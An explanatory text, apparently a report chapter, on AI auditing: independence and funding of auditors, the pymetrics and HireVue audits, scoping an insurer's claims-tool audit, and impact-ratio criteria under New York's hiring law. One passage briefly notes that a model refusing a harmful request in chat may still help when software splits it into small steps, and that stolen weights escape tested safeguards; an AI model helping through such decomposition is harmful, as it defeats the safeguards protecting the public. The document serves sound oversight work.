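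Pymetrics agreed to pay Northeastern University $104,465 in three instalments, the last due within 30 days of the project's completion date, according to the university's *University-Industry Sponsored Research Agreement*. The auditors, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, say they received all the money before they delivered their findings, so pymetrics could not have withheld payment because it disliked the findings. Their report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, loosely calls the payments "up-front", although they were due in instalments.

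Under the contract, pymetrics could read any publication 30 days in advance and have proprietary information removed, but it could not edit the results or stop the researchers from publishing them. If the researchers found problems, the company had the same 30 days to start repairs and could have the repairs described alongside the findings. In *Algorithm Audits*, Wilson also discloses a promise not to take a job with any of pymetrics's competitors. That promise protected the company's secrets, but it was not a cooling-off rule, which would have restricted jobs at pymetrics itself.

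The two sides also agreed on what the audit would exclude. The auditors would not question the choice of the four-fifths rule, or test combined groups such as Black women, which US regulators did not treat as protected groups. The company had been interested in such groups, but choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard outside the regulations might have exposed it to legal disputes. The auditors did not examine whether the games measured anything relevant to a job, because they considered this beyond their competence as computer scientists. They also did not examine the company's yearly checks on models already in use.

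Within these limits, the auditors were thorough. They read the source code, worked through records of seven completed client projects, and kept their tests secret from the company. They tried to get a biased model past the checks by inventing data about a client's employees, and every attempt failed. They also found a weakness in the software, which did not stop a pymetrics data scientist from releasing a model without checking it for bias. The company relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors thought reasonable. They concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to the limits they had stated.

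Critics objected mainly to how the auditors and the company set the questions. Raji and colleagues argue that the "cooperative audit", as the auditors called it, compromised independence by letting the company help frame the questions. *A Silicon Valley love triangle* (Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury, 2022) gives it as an example of an audit limited to a narrow range of concerns that the developer set in advance. In *The Algorithmic Auditing Trap*, Sloane complains more broadly that audits can become "toothless reputation polishers" and lend respectability to tools based on pseudoscience. An audit that does not examine whether the games work is open to that criticism.

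Wilson and colleagues expected criticism over the payment. They reply that if only unpaid audits counted as objective, academics and journalists without funding could not do them, and graduate students would have to work unpaid. They published the contract and the budget so that readers could judge. On scope, they argue that an auditor needs the company's criteria in advance, since otherwise nobody can say what passing means. Their defence of the payment is fairly convincing, but their defence of the scope is weaker, because a company can set the criteria in advance without helping to decide which questions the audit leaves out.

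*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) later showed how much the scope mattered. It analysed 4.2 million applications that pymetrics's models scored between December 2018 and December 2022. No racial group fell below the four-fifths threshold when all applications were pooled. But US guidelines apply the rule to each job separately, and 10.6% of the positions the researchers could test showed adverse impact against Black applicants. Pymetrics had supplied the data under an agreement that gave it no right to edit, restrict or veto the research.

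The 2020 auditors checked whether models passed a test on a reference group before release, and warned that this group might not resemble real applicants, so these results do not show that the auditors were lenient. But employers who read that pymetrics had passed could easily have believed that its models complied with the rule when assessing real applicants, which the auditors had not set out to check.

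Researchers who audited Humantic AI, a company that predicts job candidates' personalities, made the opposite choice and turned down the company's offer to collaborate. According to *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (2022), they paid $2,250 for an ordinary membership, and Humantic AI made the offer after noticing the evaluation a week in. They refused because they wanted to avoid a conflict of interest. This protected them from the criticism that the company had shaped their questions, but they gave up possible access to the underlying data and the model's parameters and could examine only what a paying customer would see.

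### Internal audit at frontier developers

Internal auditors have the access that the Humantic AI researchers gave up, but they work for the company they audit. The main protection for their independence is that they report to the board rather than to the managers whose work they examine. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) applies this arrangement to the companies that build the most capable AI. The head of internal audit would propose a plan for the board to approve, and the auditors would work separately from the product and safety teams and have no incentives tied to a model's release.

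A direct line to the board can stop a product manager from burying a finding. Raji and colleagues mention that Google dismissed researchers and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, and that Facebook reportedly suppressed warnings from its researchers. Access to the board might have helped these researchers, but the board would not have been required to act.

The arrangement works less well when the board's own decision is in question. If directors approved a model's release over the safety team's objections, an internal auditor who criticises the release has to report to those same directors. Outsiders may never learn what the auditor found. Gomez and colleagues accept that outsiders can see in-house work as "marking one's own homework". They also warn that drawing auditors from the safety teams brings back self-review unless the company imposes a cooling-off period.

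A good reporting line is also weak evidence that the technical safeguards work. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had written policies for handling security incidents but left known vulnerabilities unpatched before its 2017 data breach.

They favour keeping a head of internal audit inside the company and bringing in outside specialists for particular reviews. The company can then limit who sees its most sensitive material while still getting an outside opinion. In their example, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers about a detailed list of assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence directly, so its conclusion still depended on Anthropic answering truthfully.

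### Who should pay the auditor?

In the United States, companies choose and pay the private auditors who check financial statements, children's products and organic labels. Most external AI auditors work the same way. A company's power to choose its auditor may matter as much as the payment. Raji and colleagues cite research showing that car owners who can choose their inspector pick lenient ones and are less likely to return to a testing station that fails them. Raji and colleagues argue that if a developer also sets the audit's scope and the auditor's access, and has to do little about the findings, the audit may be hard to distinguish from self-assessment.

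Auditors could instead be paid from a common fund. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors were more accurate when their fees came from a pool distributed by the government than when the firms they inspected paid them. A levy on developers could finance a fund for AI audits, so that the industry still bore the cost. But someone would have to decide what each audit is worth, and because a flat fee pays the same for careless work as for careful work, someone would also have to check the auditors.

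A regulator or accreditation body could also assign the auditor. Developers could no longer look for a lenient one, and an auditor would not lose the next job by giving an adverse conclusion. The assigning body would have to know which auditors are competent, and public bodies have made technical mistakes too. Raji and colleagues note that the US government's regular tests of facial recognition missed large differences in error rates between racial groups for years, until outside researchers published their own results. Political pressure could also replace commercial pressure if a government wanted a favored domestic company to pass.

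Another possible client is a company that insures the developer against claims for harm. It would lose money if it trusted a flattering audit, so it has a reason to hire a strict auditor. But its interest is limited to the losses it covers, so it may not care about a chatbot that wastes users' time or slowly weakens public trust, because nobody will file a claim for that. Insurers can also refuse to cover AI at all. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' pending requests to exclude it.

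Brundage and colleagues also propose measures that would help even if developers keep paying their auditors. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, and standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable auditor. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, could withdraw accreditation from firms that do poor work. Congress created the Board in 2002 after the collapse of Enron, which had paid the same accounting firm, Arthur Andersen, for both auditing and consulting.

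### The case for letting advisers audit

Advisers have often spent months learning how a system works, and a new auditor has to learn it again at the client's expense and may miss things. The studies that Raji and colleagues review describe a tradeoff between bias and expertise, in which auditors learn more about a firm the longer they work with it but may also grow too close to it. Evidence on requiring auditors to rotate is mixed. One study of financial audits found few benefits from changing the lead partner, although companies corrected their past accounts more often in the first two years after a change, which suggests that the new partners found errors their predecessors had missed.

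Strict separation could also leave too few auditors. In 2021 Chowdhury told The Markup that only about 10 to 20 reputable firms offered reviews of algorithms. That count is old, but people who can examine the most advanced models are still scarce. If five firms can test a kind of model and its developer has taken advice from four of them, a strict rule leaves one candidate, which can charge what it likes and may be the weakest of the five. A developer could also hire the toughest firms as advisers to keep them from auditing it.

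This is a good argument for using what advisers know, but they can contribute without signing the opinion. A new auditor can read the adviser's working papers, interview the consultants and rerun their tests, treating all of it as evidence from the auditee's side. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia where no single organisation has enough expertise, so a small independent firm could lead an audit and hire specialists who have never worked on the system. If only a former adviser can do the job, separate staff and full disclosure would reduce the risk. In the insurer's case, the regulator could then decide how far to trust an opinion on the photograph rule from the firm that suggested the rule.

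## How is the scope of an audit of one AI system set?

Once the regulator accepts that a firm is independent enough to audit the claims tool, the firm has to set the audit's scope, which specifies the system, version, uses, period and questions the audit covers and those it leaves out. If the firm examines the wrong version of the tool, or the wrong three months, it can carry out every test properly and still mislead the regulator.

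The IIA's *Engagement Planning*, a 2026 guide to objectives and scope, tells internal auditors to start with the purpose of the engagement, then assess the risks, set the scope, and work out what staff and time they need. The order can vary. Its main example is an audit of staff expenses, so AI auditors have to add items of their own, such as the version of the model.

### The reader and the decision

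The regulator needs the error rate among the insurer's real payments to decide whether the insurer may keep using the tool. Another insurer that is thinking of buying the tool wants to know how the tool would treat its own customers, and a quarter of the first insurer's claims can show that only partly. The first insurer's board might mostly want to know whether anyone could change the payment threshold unnoticed, in which case the auditor would spend more time on software logs than on payments.

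The IIA advises auditors to check separately that they can achieve each objective within the scope. Suppose the regulator also asks whether the insurer's controls over the threshold work. The auditors can't answer that from any sample of payments, so they have to widen the scope to include the log of changes and the managers who approve them.

Auditors also need to understand the system before they can say which parts matter. Lam and colleagues call this step target scoping. The auditor sends the auditee a questionnaire or interviews its staff to learn how the system works, who uses it, and what the auditee has already tested.

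### The version and its uses

A scope statement should name the version of the system being audited, because "the claims tool" alone is too vague. If the insurer replaced version 4.1 with version 4.2 in the middle of August, a single error rate for the quarter would mix two systems, and it could look acceptable even if version 4.2 performed badly. The settings matter as much as the version number. For the claims tool, the main setting is the payment threshold. For a chatbot, the settings include the developer's standing instructions, the input and output filters, and the other software the model can operate. The auditor should also confirm that the version being tested is the one customers use.

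Some vendors run a separate model for each client, and an auditor can't examine them all. If the vendor picks which models are audited, it can pick its best ones. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* recommends a random sample of models, or a separate random sample from each type, such as models for sales jobs and for customer service jobs.

The scope also has to state who uses the system, where, and for what. The insurer's tool handles private customers' claims for phones and suitcases. If the sales department started using the same scores to decide whose premium to raise, that would be a new use, and evidence about payments would be little help in judging it.

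### Where the system ends

Suppose the claims tool has, besides the scoring model, the claim form and the bank link, a chatbot that helps customers fill in the form and a language model, rented from a supplier, that reads their descriptions of what happened. The claim records and the staff who can change the threshold might also be part of the system. To set the boundary, the auditor can ask whether a fault in each part could change the answer to the regulator's question. A fault in the bank link could change it, for example by paying a claim twice, but slow work by the assessors who handle referred claims could not, because the 2% limit applies only to automatic payments.

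The scope of an audit should rarely stop at the model, as an example from Lam and colleagues shows. A hiring tool ranks candidates and displays them in pages, and recruiters are much more likely to contact people on the first page. An auditor who looked only at the scores might find small differences between groups and miss that these differences determine who appears on the first page. Lam and colleagues want an auditor who discovers this to tell the auditor measuring bias, who can then check whether the auditee's measure accounts for the pages.

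Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, set an even wider scope. Their process runs from the original case for building a system to monitoring it in use. It covers leaders, designers, developers, the staff who put the system into service, its users, and the communities it affects. A chart lists who is responsible for what at each stage, and the auditor interviews each group about its part. They tried this on two real systems, one that tags business documents at a large company and one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. There is only early evidence that the process works, but the chart is a practical way to find people a technical diagram leaves out.

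The scope should include suppliers that the system depends on. The IIA's sample scope for the expenses audit, for example, includes the outside software that staff use to submit their claims. An auditor who cannot examine a supplier's product closely should report that gap rather than leave the product out of scope.

### Risks and materiality

Auditors don't have time to examine every risk, so the IIA tells internal auditors to rank them. It suggests listing the risks in a table, with their severity and the controls that should contain them, then plotting each risk on a chart by likelihood and impact. For the claims tool, the table might look like this, with a column added for the auditor's decision.

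| Risk | Severity | Control | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers send old or false photographs | High | Software compares each photograph with earlier claims | Examine in depth |
| A manager lowers the threshold to clear a backlog | High | A second manager must approve | Examine in depth |
| The tool pays the same claim twice | Medium | The bank link rejects duplicates | Check the records |
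| A power cut stops the tool | Low | Staff handle claims by hand | Leave out, because it delays payments without making them wrong |

A general-purpose model has no single job, so its auditor needs to start with a longer list of possible harms. Brundage and colleagues propose four categories for frontier developers: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security failures, and harms from how people interact with AI, such as emotional dependence. They leave out slower changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI. Bogen describes how an auditor can briefly examine every harm on such a list, then use the results to choose a few for closer study.

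Materiality, the test of whether something would change an intended user's decision, narrows the work further. In the IIA's expenses example, the auditors might examine every payment or only those above a set amount. A cut-off suits a question about lost money, but it would be a mistake for the claims tool, because the insurer's promise is measured in payments, not dollars. If 1,500 of the quarter's 10,000 payments were for less than $30 and the auditor skipped them, the audit would miss the errors even if all 1,500 were wrong.

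A safer test is whether the conclusion would change if everything in the part left out were wrong. Suppose the 10,000 payments include 40 from a trial with broken spectacles. If 1.4% of the other payments are wrong, as the insurer's data scientist found for March, then errors in all 40 would bring the total to about 1.8%, still under the limit, so the auditor can reasonably leave them out. But if 1.8% of the other payments are wrong, the same 40 could push the total to 2.2%, and the auditor would have to go back and check them.

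A problem that affects few payments can also be material. If a manager once lowered the threshold for an afternoon and deleted the record, this might have affected only ten payments. The regulator would probably still want to know, because the insurer's other records may be unreliable too.

### Period, depth and exclusions

The audit period should be long enough to include the system's ordinary variation. People lose more suitcases in the summer holidays, so an audit of July to September may not show how the tool performs in January. A full year would provide better evidence, but the regulator would have to wait for it, and the insurer might change the tool several times in the meantime.

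Depth is how much work the auditor does on what is in scope. It depends partly on whether the reader needs reasonable or limited assurance. According to ICAEW's guidance on sustainability figures, *Assurance opinions on ESG metrics under ISAE 3000 (Revised)*, materiality is the same for both. An auditor giving limited assurance on the claims tool may therefore test fewer payments, but may not treat a 3% error rate as close enough to 2%.

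The scope should also list what the auditor left out and why. The IIA's standards do not require this, but its guide strongly encourages it so that readers do not misunderstand what the audit covers. Brundage and colleagues want the same from auditors of frontier developers, and suggest reasons such as limited resources, irrelevance or a refusal of access. Knowing the reason helps readers distinguish the auditor's choices, such as leaving out power cuts, from obstacles, such as having to leave out August because the insurer would not release the files. The IIA calls such an obstacle a scope limitation, and warns that a stakeholder's request to exclude something may also be one.

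The scope may also have to change during the work. If the auditors of the claims tool discover a button nobody mentioned that lets staff approve payments in bulk, they should be able to add it to the scope. In an internal audit, the IIA wants auditors to write down their reasons and get the head of internal audit's approval before the change takes effect. This protects the auditee from auditors who keep expanding the scope, and it protects the report's readers if auditors try to drop something without saying so when the results look bad.

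### Four errors of scope

Brundage and colleagues describe four ways an auditor of a frontier developer can make an abstraction error, which means mistaking a part for the whole. An auditor at an insurer can make the error in the same four ways.

Portfolio blindness means auditing only the most visible or best-behaved system. A frontier developer may have a public chatbot, research models, previews for partners, special versions for large customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than anything it sells. An auditor might correctly find that the chatbot is well controlled and never see the internal tool that can alter the company's software. The insurer might offer its main brand for audit while a cheaper brand runs an old version of the claims tool.

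Configuration drift occurs when the auditor examines the right system, but its settings differ from those customers had at the time or change later. A developer can make a system riskier without changing the model by relaxing a filter, connecting a new tool, or sending some users' requests to a different model. At the insurer, a manager could lower the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 a week after the auditors leave. The report would still describe "version 4.2", and a reader could not tell that version 4.2 now pays claims it used to refer.

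A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. A model may refuse a harmful request in an ordinary chat but help with the same project when other software breaks it into many small steps. The insurer's chatbot might be good at telling customers which details are missing from a claim, and the claims tool might be good at rejecting incomplete claims. Together, they could help a dishonest customer revise a claim until it is paid. An auditor who tested each one separately would find nothing wrong. Conversely, strong controls elsewhere in a system can make a worrying model fairly safe.

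The last error is drawing the security boundary in the wrong place. A developer may protect its public service with passwords, usage limits and monitoring, but leave the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, on a poorly guarded server. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the safeguards that the auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier developers have already had research secrets stolen. An auditor of the insurer could make the same mistake by testing the customer login but ignoring a contractor who can edit the file containing the threshold.

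### One system or the whole company?

Because of these errors, Brundage and colleagues want auditors of frontier developers to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and its governance. Hardware matters because a large amount of unexplained computing could mean the company is training or running a model it has not mentioned. Governance matters partly because it affects how far an auditor can trust everything else. For example, a safety report is weaker evidence if its writer was under pressure to approve a release quickly.

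Lam and colleagues argue for a narrow audit of one system. They say a precise scope makes it possible to measure how well an audit was done and compare it with others, and makes auditing affordable for organisations that use dozens or hundreds of algorithms. A regulator with reports on 20 insurers' claims tools, all covering the same question over the same quarter, could see at once which insurers need attention. Reports on 20 whole companies would be much harder to compare, and Brundage and colleagues accept that researchers still need to develop a standard way of combining so many kinds of evidence.

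Lam and colleagues admit that a narrow audit is only as good as the question it is set to answer. New York City's law on hiring tools requires auditors to calculate differences between groups but does not require employers to act on them. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US non-profit, says the law appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. Even reports that are easy to compare are not much use if they all leave out the main problem. CDT's *Assessing AI* (2025) argues that checks on specific claims can motivate companies to meet expectations, but that uncovering the important risks also requires investigations with no limits on scope.

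The two proposals are more similar in practice than they look. When Lam and colleagues wrote criteria for audits under the New York law, they added questions about who in the company is accountable for bias and whether the company had assessed the risks, because they did not think an auditor could trust the figures without that context. Brundage and colleagues accept an audit of a single system as their lowest level of assurance, as long as nobody treats it as a verdict on the company. They roughly estimate that such an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and that one at the next level, which looks at the company more broadly, would cost $1 million or more. Both groups have an interest in how audits are scoped. Lam and colleagues all worked for a business that sells narrow audits, and some of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that assess frontier developers.

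For the claims tool, the narrow audit is better. The regulator has a specific question that can be answered from the insurer's records, and examining the whole insurer would take longer without making the error rate much more certain. For a frontier developer, Brundage and colleagues have the stronger case. The public wants to know whether the company is controlling its risks, and outsiders can't choose the right system to audit if they don't know which systems exist. A narrow audit of such a company can still be useful, but it avoids the four errors only if its conclusion is as narrow as its scope and people who quote it don't broaden it.

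### The HireVue audit

The consultancy ORCAA's audit of HireVue is a well-known example of an audit whose limited scope was left out of later accounts. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers work done in April and May of that year on HireVue's ready-made assessments for early-career candidates. Candidates answered questions on video and played psychological games, and algorithms scored them in eight areas, including communication and adaptability. In the case ORCAA examined, the software then ranked the candidates. Those at the top got an interview, those at the bottom were rejected, and a person reviewed the rest.

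ORCAA read HireVue's documents and interviewed its staff, a client, a fairness researcher, and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates, asking how the assessments could fail and how failure would affect them. This revealed at least one problem. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for a person to score, and an analysis prompted by the audit found that the rate differed between ethnic groups, mainly because of very short answers such as "I don't know". HireVue then began scoring short answers by algorithm, which eliminated the difference.

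In its report, ORCAA wrote that this was "not a comprehensive audit" and that the case was not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business. It had encouraged HireVue to pick a challenging case because hard cases are more informative. The audit left out custom assessments, which predict results such as a candidate's future sales. It considered whether the algorithms' scores matched those a trained reviewer or a psychological test would give, which is a different question from whether high scorers do the job well. ORCAA also relied on HireVue's statements about which repairs were finished and about data security, which was outside ORCAA's expertise.

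HireVue (2021) announced the results in a press release the following January. ORCAA had written that "the assessments", meaning the ready-made ones, worked as advertised on fairness and bias. The press release quoted this as "[HireVue] assessments", which a reader could easily take to mean all of them. It mentioned early-career candidates but called the case "representative", although ORCAA had warned that it might not be. HireVue's blog post *Industry leadership* also used the word "representative", while describing the case as complex and challenging.

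Readers who wanted to check had to sign a legal agreement before opening the eight-page report, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*. Brookings accused HireVue of misrepresenting the audit. It also criticised the audit because ORCAA had relied on documents without analysing HireVue's data or testing its models, and had not covered the types of model most likely to be biased. Brookings suggested that the work might count as a case study or a review under clear professional standards. Liz O'Sullivan, who co-founded a company that monitors AI for bias, told The Markup that turning ORCAA's careful analysis into marketing was "undermining the legitimacy of the whole field".

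HireVue replied that it had made the report public and that the press release specified the scenario. Its chief data scientist said that the case overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates took, and that the company had not limited ORCAA's access. Even if both claims are true, substantial overlap does not establish that the case was representative, and it does not help a candidate who took a custom assessment. HireVue's chief executive also told Fortune that only about 20% of customers used the predictive feature (*HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, 2021).

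HireVue is mostly to blame for the confusion, but ORCAA could have made its conclusion harder to misread. "Work as advertised" is a broad phrase for a conclusion based mainly on documents and interviews, and it is easy to quote without the page of qualifications before it. A sentence naming the product, the use and the method would have been a better audit conclusion, though less useful as publicity. HireVue later hired another firm, DCI Consulting Group, for a bias audit under the New York City law, which itself sets the minimum scope (HireVue, 2023).

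### A scope statement for the claims tool

The auditor of the claims tool could put the whole scope in one paragraph, with the exclusions next to the claim they qualify:

> This audit gives the insurance regulator reasonable assurance on whether fewer than 2% of the payments that the insurer's claims tool made automatically from 1 July to 30 September 2026 were wrong. The regulator will use it to help decide whether the insurer may keep using the tool. A payment is wrong if a trained assessor would have refused the claim. We cover version 4.2 of the tool as customers used it, with a payment threshold of 0.90, for phone and suitcase claims from private customers in all districts. The tool includes the claim form, the chatbot that helps customers fill it in, the rented language model that reads their descriptions, the model that scores each claim, the link to the bank, and the staff who can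 change the threshold. We leave out claims that the tool referred to assessors, because the insurer's statement does not concern them, and 40 payments from a trial of claims for broken spectacles, because they are too few to change our conclusion. We also leave out waiting times and differences between groups of customers, because the regulator did not ask about them, and the language model's training data and internal workings, because its supplier refused us access. Our conclusion applies only to these three months. Nobody should use it as evidence of the tool's current performance after 30 September 2027, or after any of these changes: a new or retrained model, including an update by the supplier; a lower payment threshold; a new kind of claim, customer or country; or new instructions for the chatbot. The insurer will tell the regulator about any such change within five working days.

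The conclusion about July to September stays true if the tool changes later, but the change can make it useless as a guide to the tool in use today, which is how most people would read it. An expiry date alone is weak protection against this. Under New York City's yearly rule, for example, a company could replace its model two weeks after the audit and still have a recent report on a system it no longer uses.

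Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and which kinds of change require a new evaluation. After such a change, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until an auditor has reviewed it. Companies would warn their auditors of changes in advance.

It can be hard to decide which changes are material. A new language model should invalidate an audit, but a corrected spelling mistake on the claim form should not. Many changes fall in between, and for frontier models, people have not yet agreed on how large a change in capability must be to count as material. Under the statement above, lowering the threshold is material but raising it is not, because a higher threshold makes the tool pay fewer doubtful claims. If the regulator cared about how long customers wait, raising the threshold would also be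 material, since more claims would go to assessors.

### When the model's supplier gives no access

The supplier of the language model has no contract with the auditor and may refuse to reveal anything about the model, and the insurer can't provide information it doesn't have. Many companies that build on rented models are probably in this position.

Despite the refusal, the auditor can answer the 2% question by taking real payments, having assessors decide the claims again, and counting the errors. This doesn't require knowing how the language model works. If the model misread a description and the tool paid a claim it should have rejected, the error will be in the payment records. The auditor can therefore keep the model inside the boundary as a working part of the tool and exclude only its internals, as the sample statement does.

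It is harder to know how long the result will remain useful, because the supplier might update the model without telling anyone. The auditor can check whether the insurer's contract fixes the version or requires notice of changes, and whether the insurer regularly reruns a set of old claims to see if the answers have changed. If neither safeguard is in place, the report should say that the insurer might not notice when one of the conditions for relying on the result no longer holds. The audit can also cover how the insurer selects and supervises suppliers, since the insurer chose this one. When an engagement involves third parties, internal auditors who follow the IIA's standards must apply its separate requirements on them.

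The auditor may also be able to use someone else's audit of the supplier, after checking that it covers the same model version and a relevant question. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model is fully credible only if the frontier model has been audited too. This requirement seems too strict for an error rate that the auditor can measure directly. It is more convincing for rare or hidden dangers that might never appear in a quarter's payments, such as a flaw that lets an attacker take control of the model.

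An auditor can't answer some questions without the supplier. If the regulator asks whether the supplier keeps customers' claims and trains new models on them, the insurer can produce a contract that forbids this, but only the supplier can show whether it complies. The IIA tells internal auditors in this position to pause the affected work, judge how serious the gap is, and raise it with management. If management can't or won't resolve it and the gap is still material, the head of internal audit reports it to the board. An external practitioner under the IAASB's standard would have to qualify the conclusion or, if a qualified conclusion would not be enough for the regulator, disclaim a conclusion or withdraw from the engagement.

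Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without good reason, which means assuming that the missing evidence is unfavourable. This is fair when the company being audited is hiding something, but less obviously fair to an insurer whose supplier refuses access to everyone. Even then, the regulator may decide that an insurer should not send customers' claims to a supplier that won't say what it does with them.

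## What is the system audited against?

A trained assessor's decision and the 2% limit are unusually clear criteria for auditing the claims tool. If the criteria are vague, as they may be when the question is about fairness, an auditor can't reach a conclusion even after choosing the right version, uses and period.

### Five marks of suitable criteria

Under ISAE 3000, the IAASB's assurance standard, criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. ICAEW defines each of these terms. If the regulator asked the firm for assurance that "the system shall be fair", that criterion would have to meet all five requirements.

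Criteria are relevant if they lead to conclusions that help the intended users make decisions. The regulator has heard that customers in some districts wait longer because the tool refers more of their claims to an assessor. A report from the firm that the tool never receives a customer's name wouldn't help the regulator decide what to do about the longer waits, even though many people would consider it fair to leave names out.

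Complete criteria include every relevant factor that could affect the conclusion. If the firm compares only how often the tool refers claims from each district, a district with an airport may look badly treated merely because its customers file more claims for lost suitcases, which are harder to judge. ciferi's *What are criteria (in assurance)?*, a short guide for practitioners, describes completeness as the characteristic auditors most often miss, since criteria can look well defined and still leave out something material.

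Reliable criteria let similarly qualified practitioners reach reasonably consistent results. "Fair" is not a reliable criterion here, because two auditors can both calculate correctly and still reach opposite conclusions. Suppose the tool refers 140 of 1,000 claims from the northern district and 220 of 1,000 from the southern one. One auditor concludes that the tool is unfair because it refers southern claims about one and a half times as often. Another looks only at claims that a trained assessor would pay. The tool refers 95 of 950 such claims in the north and 85 of 850 in the south, which is 10% in both districts, so the second auditor concludes that the tool is fair.

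Neutral criteria are free from bias. An insurer that sees both calculations before it has to define fairness will presumably prefer the second. Understandable criteria lead to clear conclusions. A customer who reads that the tool is "fair" may think this refers to the size of payments, when the regulator was asking about districts.

A usable criterion might be that, in each district, the tool refers no more than 12% of the phone claims a trained assessor would pay. The firm would need a separate criterion for suitcase claims. Some readers will still think this is the wrong way to measure fairness, but they can see what the firm measured and dispute it.

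Unless something suggests otherwise, the IAASB presumes that criteria are suitable if they come from a law or from a recognised expert body that followed an open process. Criteria a company writes for itself get no such presumption, as ciferi points out, so the firm must check the insurer's 2% promise against all five marks of suitable criteria before it accepts the engagement.

### The criterion audit

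Lam and colleagues have turned these ideas into a procedure for their criterion audit, an independent external check of a system against a law or standard. They define audit criteria as verifiable or observable conditions, all of which the system must satisfy to comply. Each condition must be precise enough for the auditor to reach an unambiguous opinion from evidence obtainable during the audit. They also want the criteria to be public and standardised, the auditors to be accredited, and at least some of the results to be published.

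The procedure has five steps. Imagine a vendor whose software selects applicants for call-centre jobs.

1. **Target scoping.** The auditor learns how the software works and whether the vendor has already tested it for bias.
2. **Documentation submission.** The vendor sends evidence for each criterion. The auditor reviews it, asks for more if necessary, and forms an initial opinion.
3. **Evidence verification.** The auditor checks that the evidence is true, for example by reading the original communication logs or watching an analyst repeat the bias calculation, and then forms a final opinion.
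4. **Publication.** The auditor publishes a report with the result for each criterion, the overall outcome and a formal opinion. The vendor may see it first, but only to correct factual errors and point out material omissions.
5. **Certification.** The software receives a certificate that records whether it passed or failed.

Like an attestation engagement, this procedure leaves the testing to the vendor. Lam and colleagues call it indirect verification. They also allow auditors to test the system themselves, but argue that auditors may be unable to judge the rigour of their own tests impartially. They concede that direct testing may better protect against rubber-stamping. Rubber-stamping seems the more serious danger, because an auditor who watches the analyst repeat a calculation can confirm the arithmetic without noticing that the vendor left its worst month out of the data.

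### The impact ratio

Lam and colleagues applied their framework to Local Law 144, New York City's law on bias audits of hiring tools. The city passed it in 2021, and the final rule took effect in July 2023. The law covers software whose score, classification or recommendation substantially assists or replaces an employer's judgement. The audit must include at least impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

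To calculate an impact ratio, the auditor first divides the number of people selected from each group by the number assessed, which gives the group's selection rate. The auditor then divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. Suppose the call-centre software assesses 1,000 applicants and selects 479 for interview.

| Group | Assessed | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
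|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 550 | 275 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Women | 450 | 204 | 45.3% | 0.91 |
| White applicants | 700 | 350 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black applicants | 300 | 129 | 43% | 0.86 |
| White men | 400 | 200 | 50% | 1.00 |
| White women | 300 | 150 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 150 | 75 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 150 | 54 | 36% | 0.72 |

The ratios for women and for Black applicants are both above 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule, but the ratio for Black women is 0.72 (36% divided by 50%). An audit that compared the sexes and the races only separately, as the pymetrics audit did, would have missed this disparity.

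The number of applicants matters too. The software assessed 150 Black women, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If it had assessed only 25 and selected 9, the ratio would still be 0.72, but the gap could easily be due to chance. Lam and colleagues therefore require a test of statistical significance alongside the ratio.

Some tools score every applicant without selecting any. For these, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The scoring rate can hide a disparity at the top of the ranking. If an employer interviews only the top 5%, half of the women could score above the median without any of them getting an interview.

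### Criteria the law does not ask for

Lam and colleagues wrote 14 criteria for these audits, and only the first eight concern the calculation that the law requires.

| Group of criteria | What the vendor must show | Examples of the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact (8) | What the tool is, which data and groups the analysis covers, what counts as being selected, and the resulting ratios | Why the data are appropriate; which settings users can change and how these affect who is selected; how uncertain the ratios are |
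| Governance (3) | Who is accountable for the risk of bias, what their duties are, and that they have carried them out | The accountable person or committee can influence changes to the product |
| Risk assessment (3) | That the vendor has identified and properly evaluated the risks of bias | The assessment is less than a year old, covers both likelihood and severity, and considers several groups of affected people |

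Lam and colleagues added the second and third groups because an impact ratio depends on many choices by the vendor. The call-centre vendor could count applicants as selected if they get an interview, if they get a job, or if the software doesn't reject them at once. Under the last definition, the ratio for Black women might be 0.95 instead of 0.72. An auditor who receives only the final figure can't easily tell whether the vendor chose the definition carefully, carelessly or because it looked best. A good risk assessment would show that the vendor had thought about where bias could arise before deciding what to measure. The governance criteria would show whether anyone had the authority to act on a bad result. Lam and colleagues also draw on research which found that mathematical measures alone miss many of the ways a system can discriminate.

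This reasoning is persuasive, but the extra criteria are hard to enforce in practice. An employer can comply with the law even if the tool fails its audit, as long as the audit is recent and a summary is public. A vendor that dislikes the governance questions can look for an auditor who doesn't ask them. Lam and colleagues themselves warn that little prevents auditors from making their audits easy to pass to win business.

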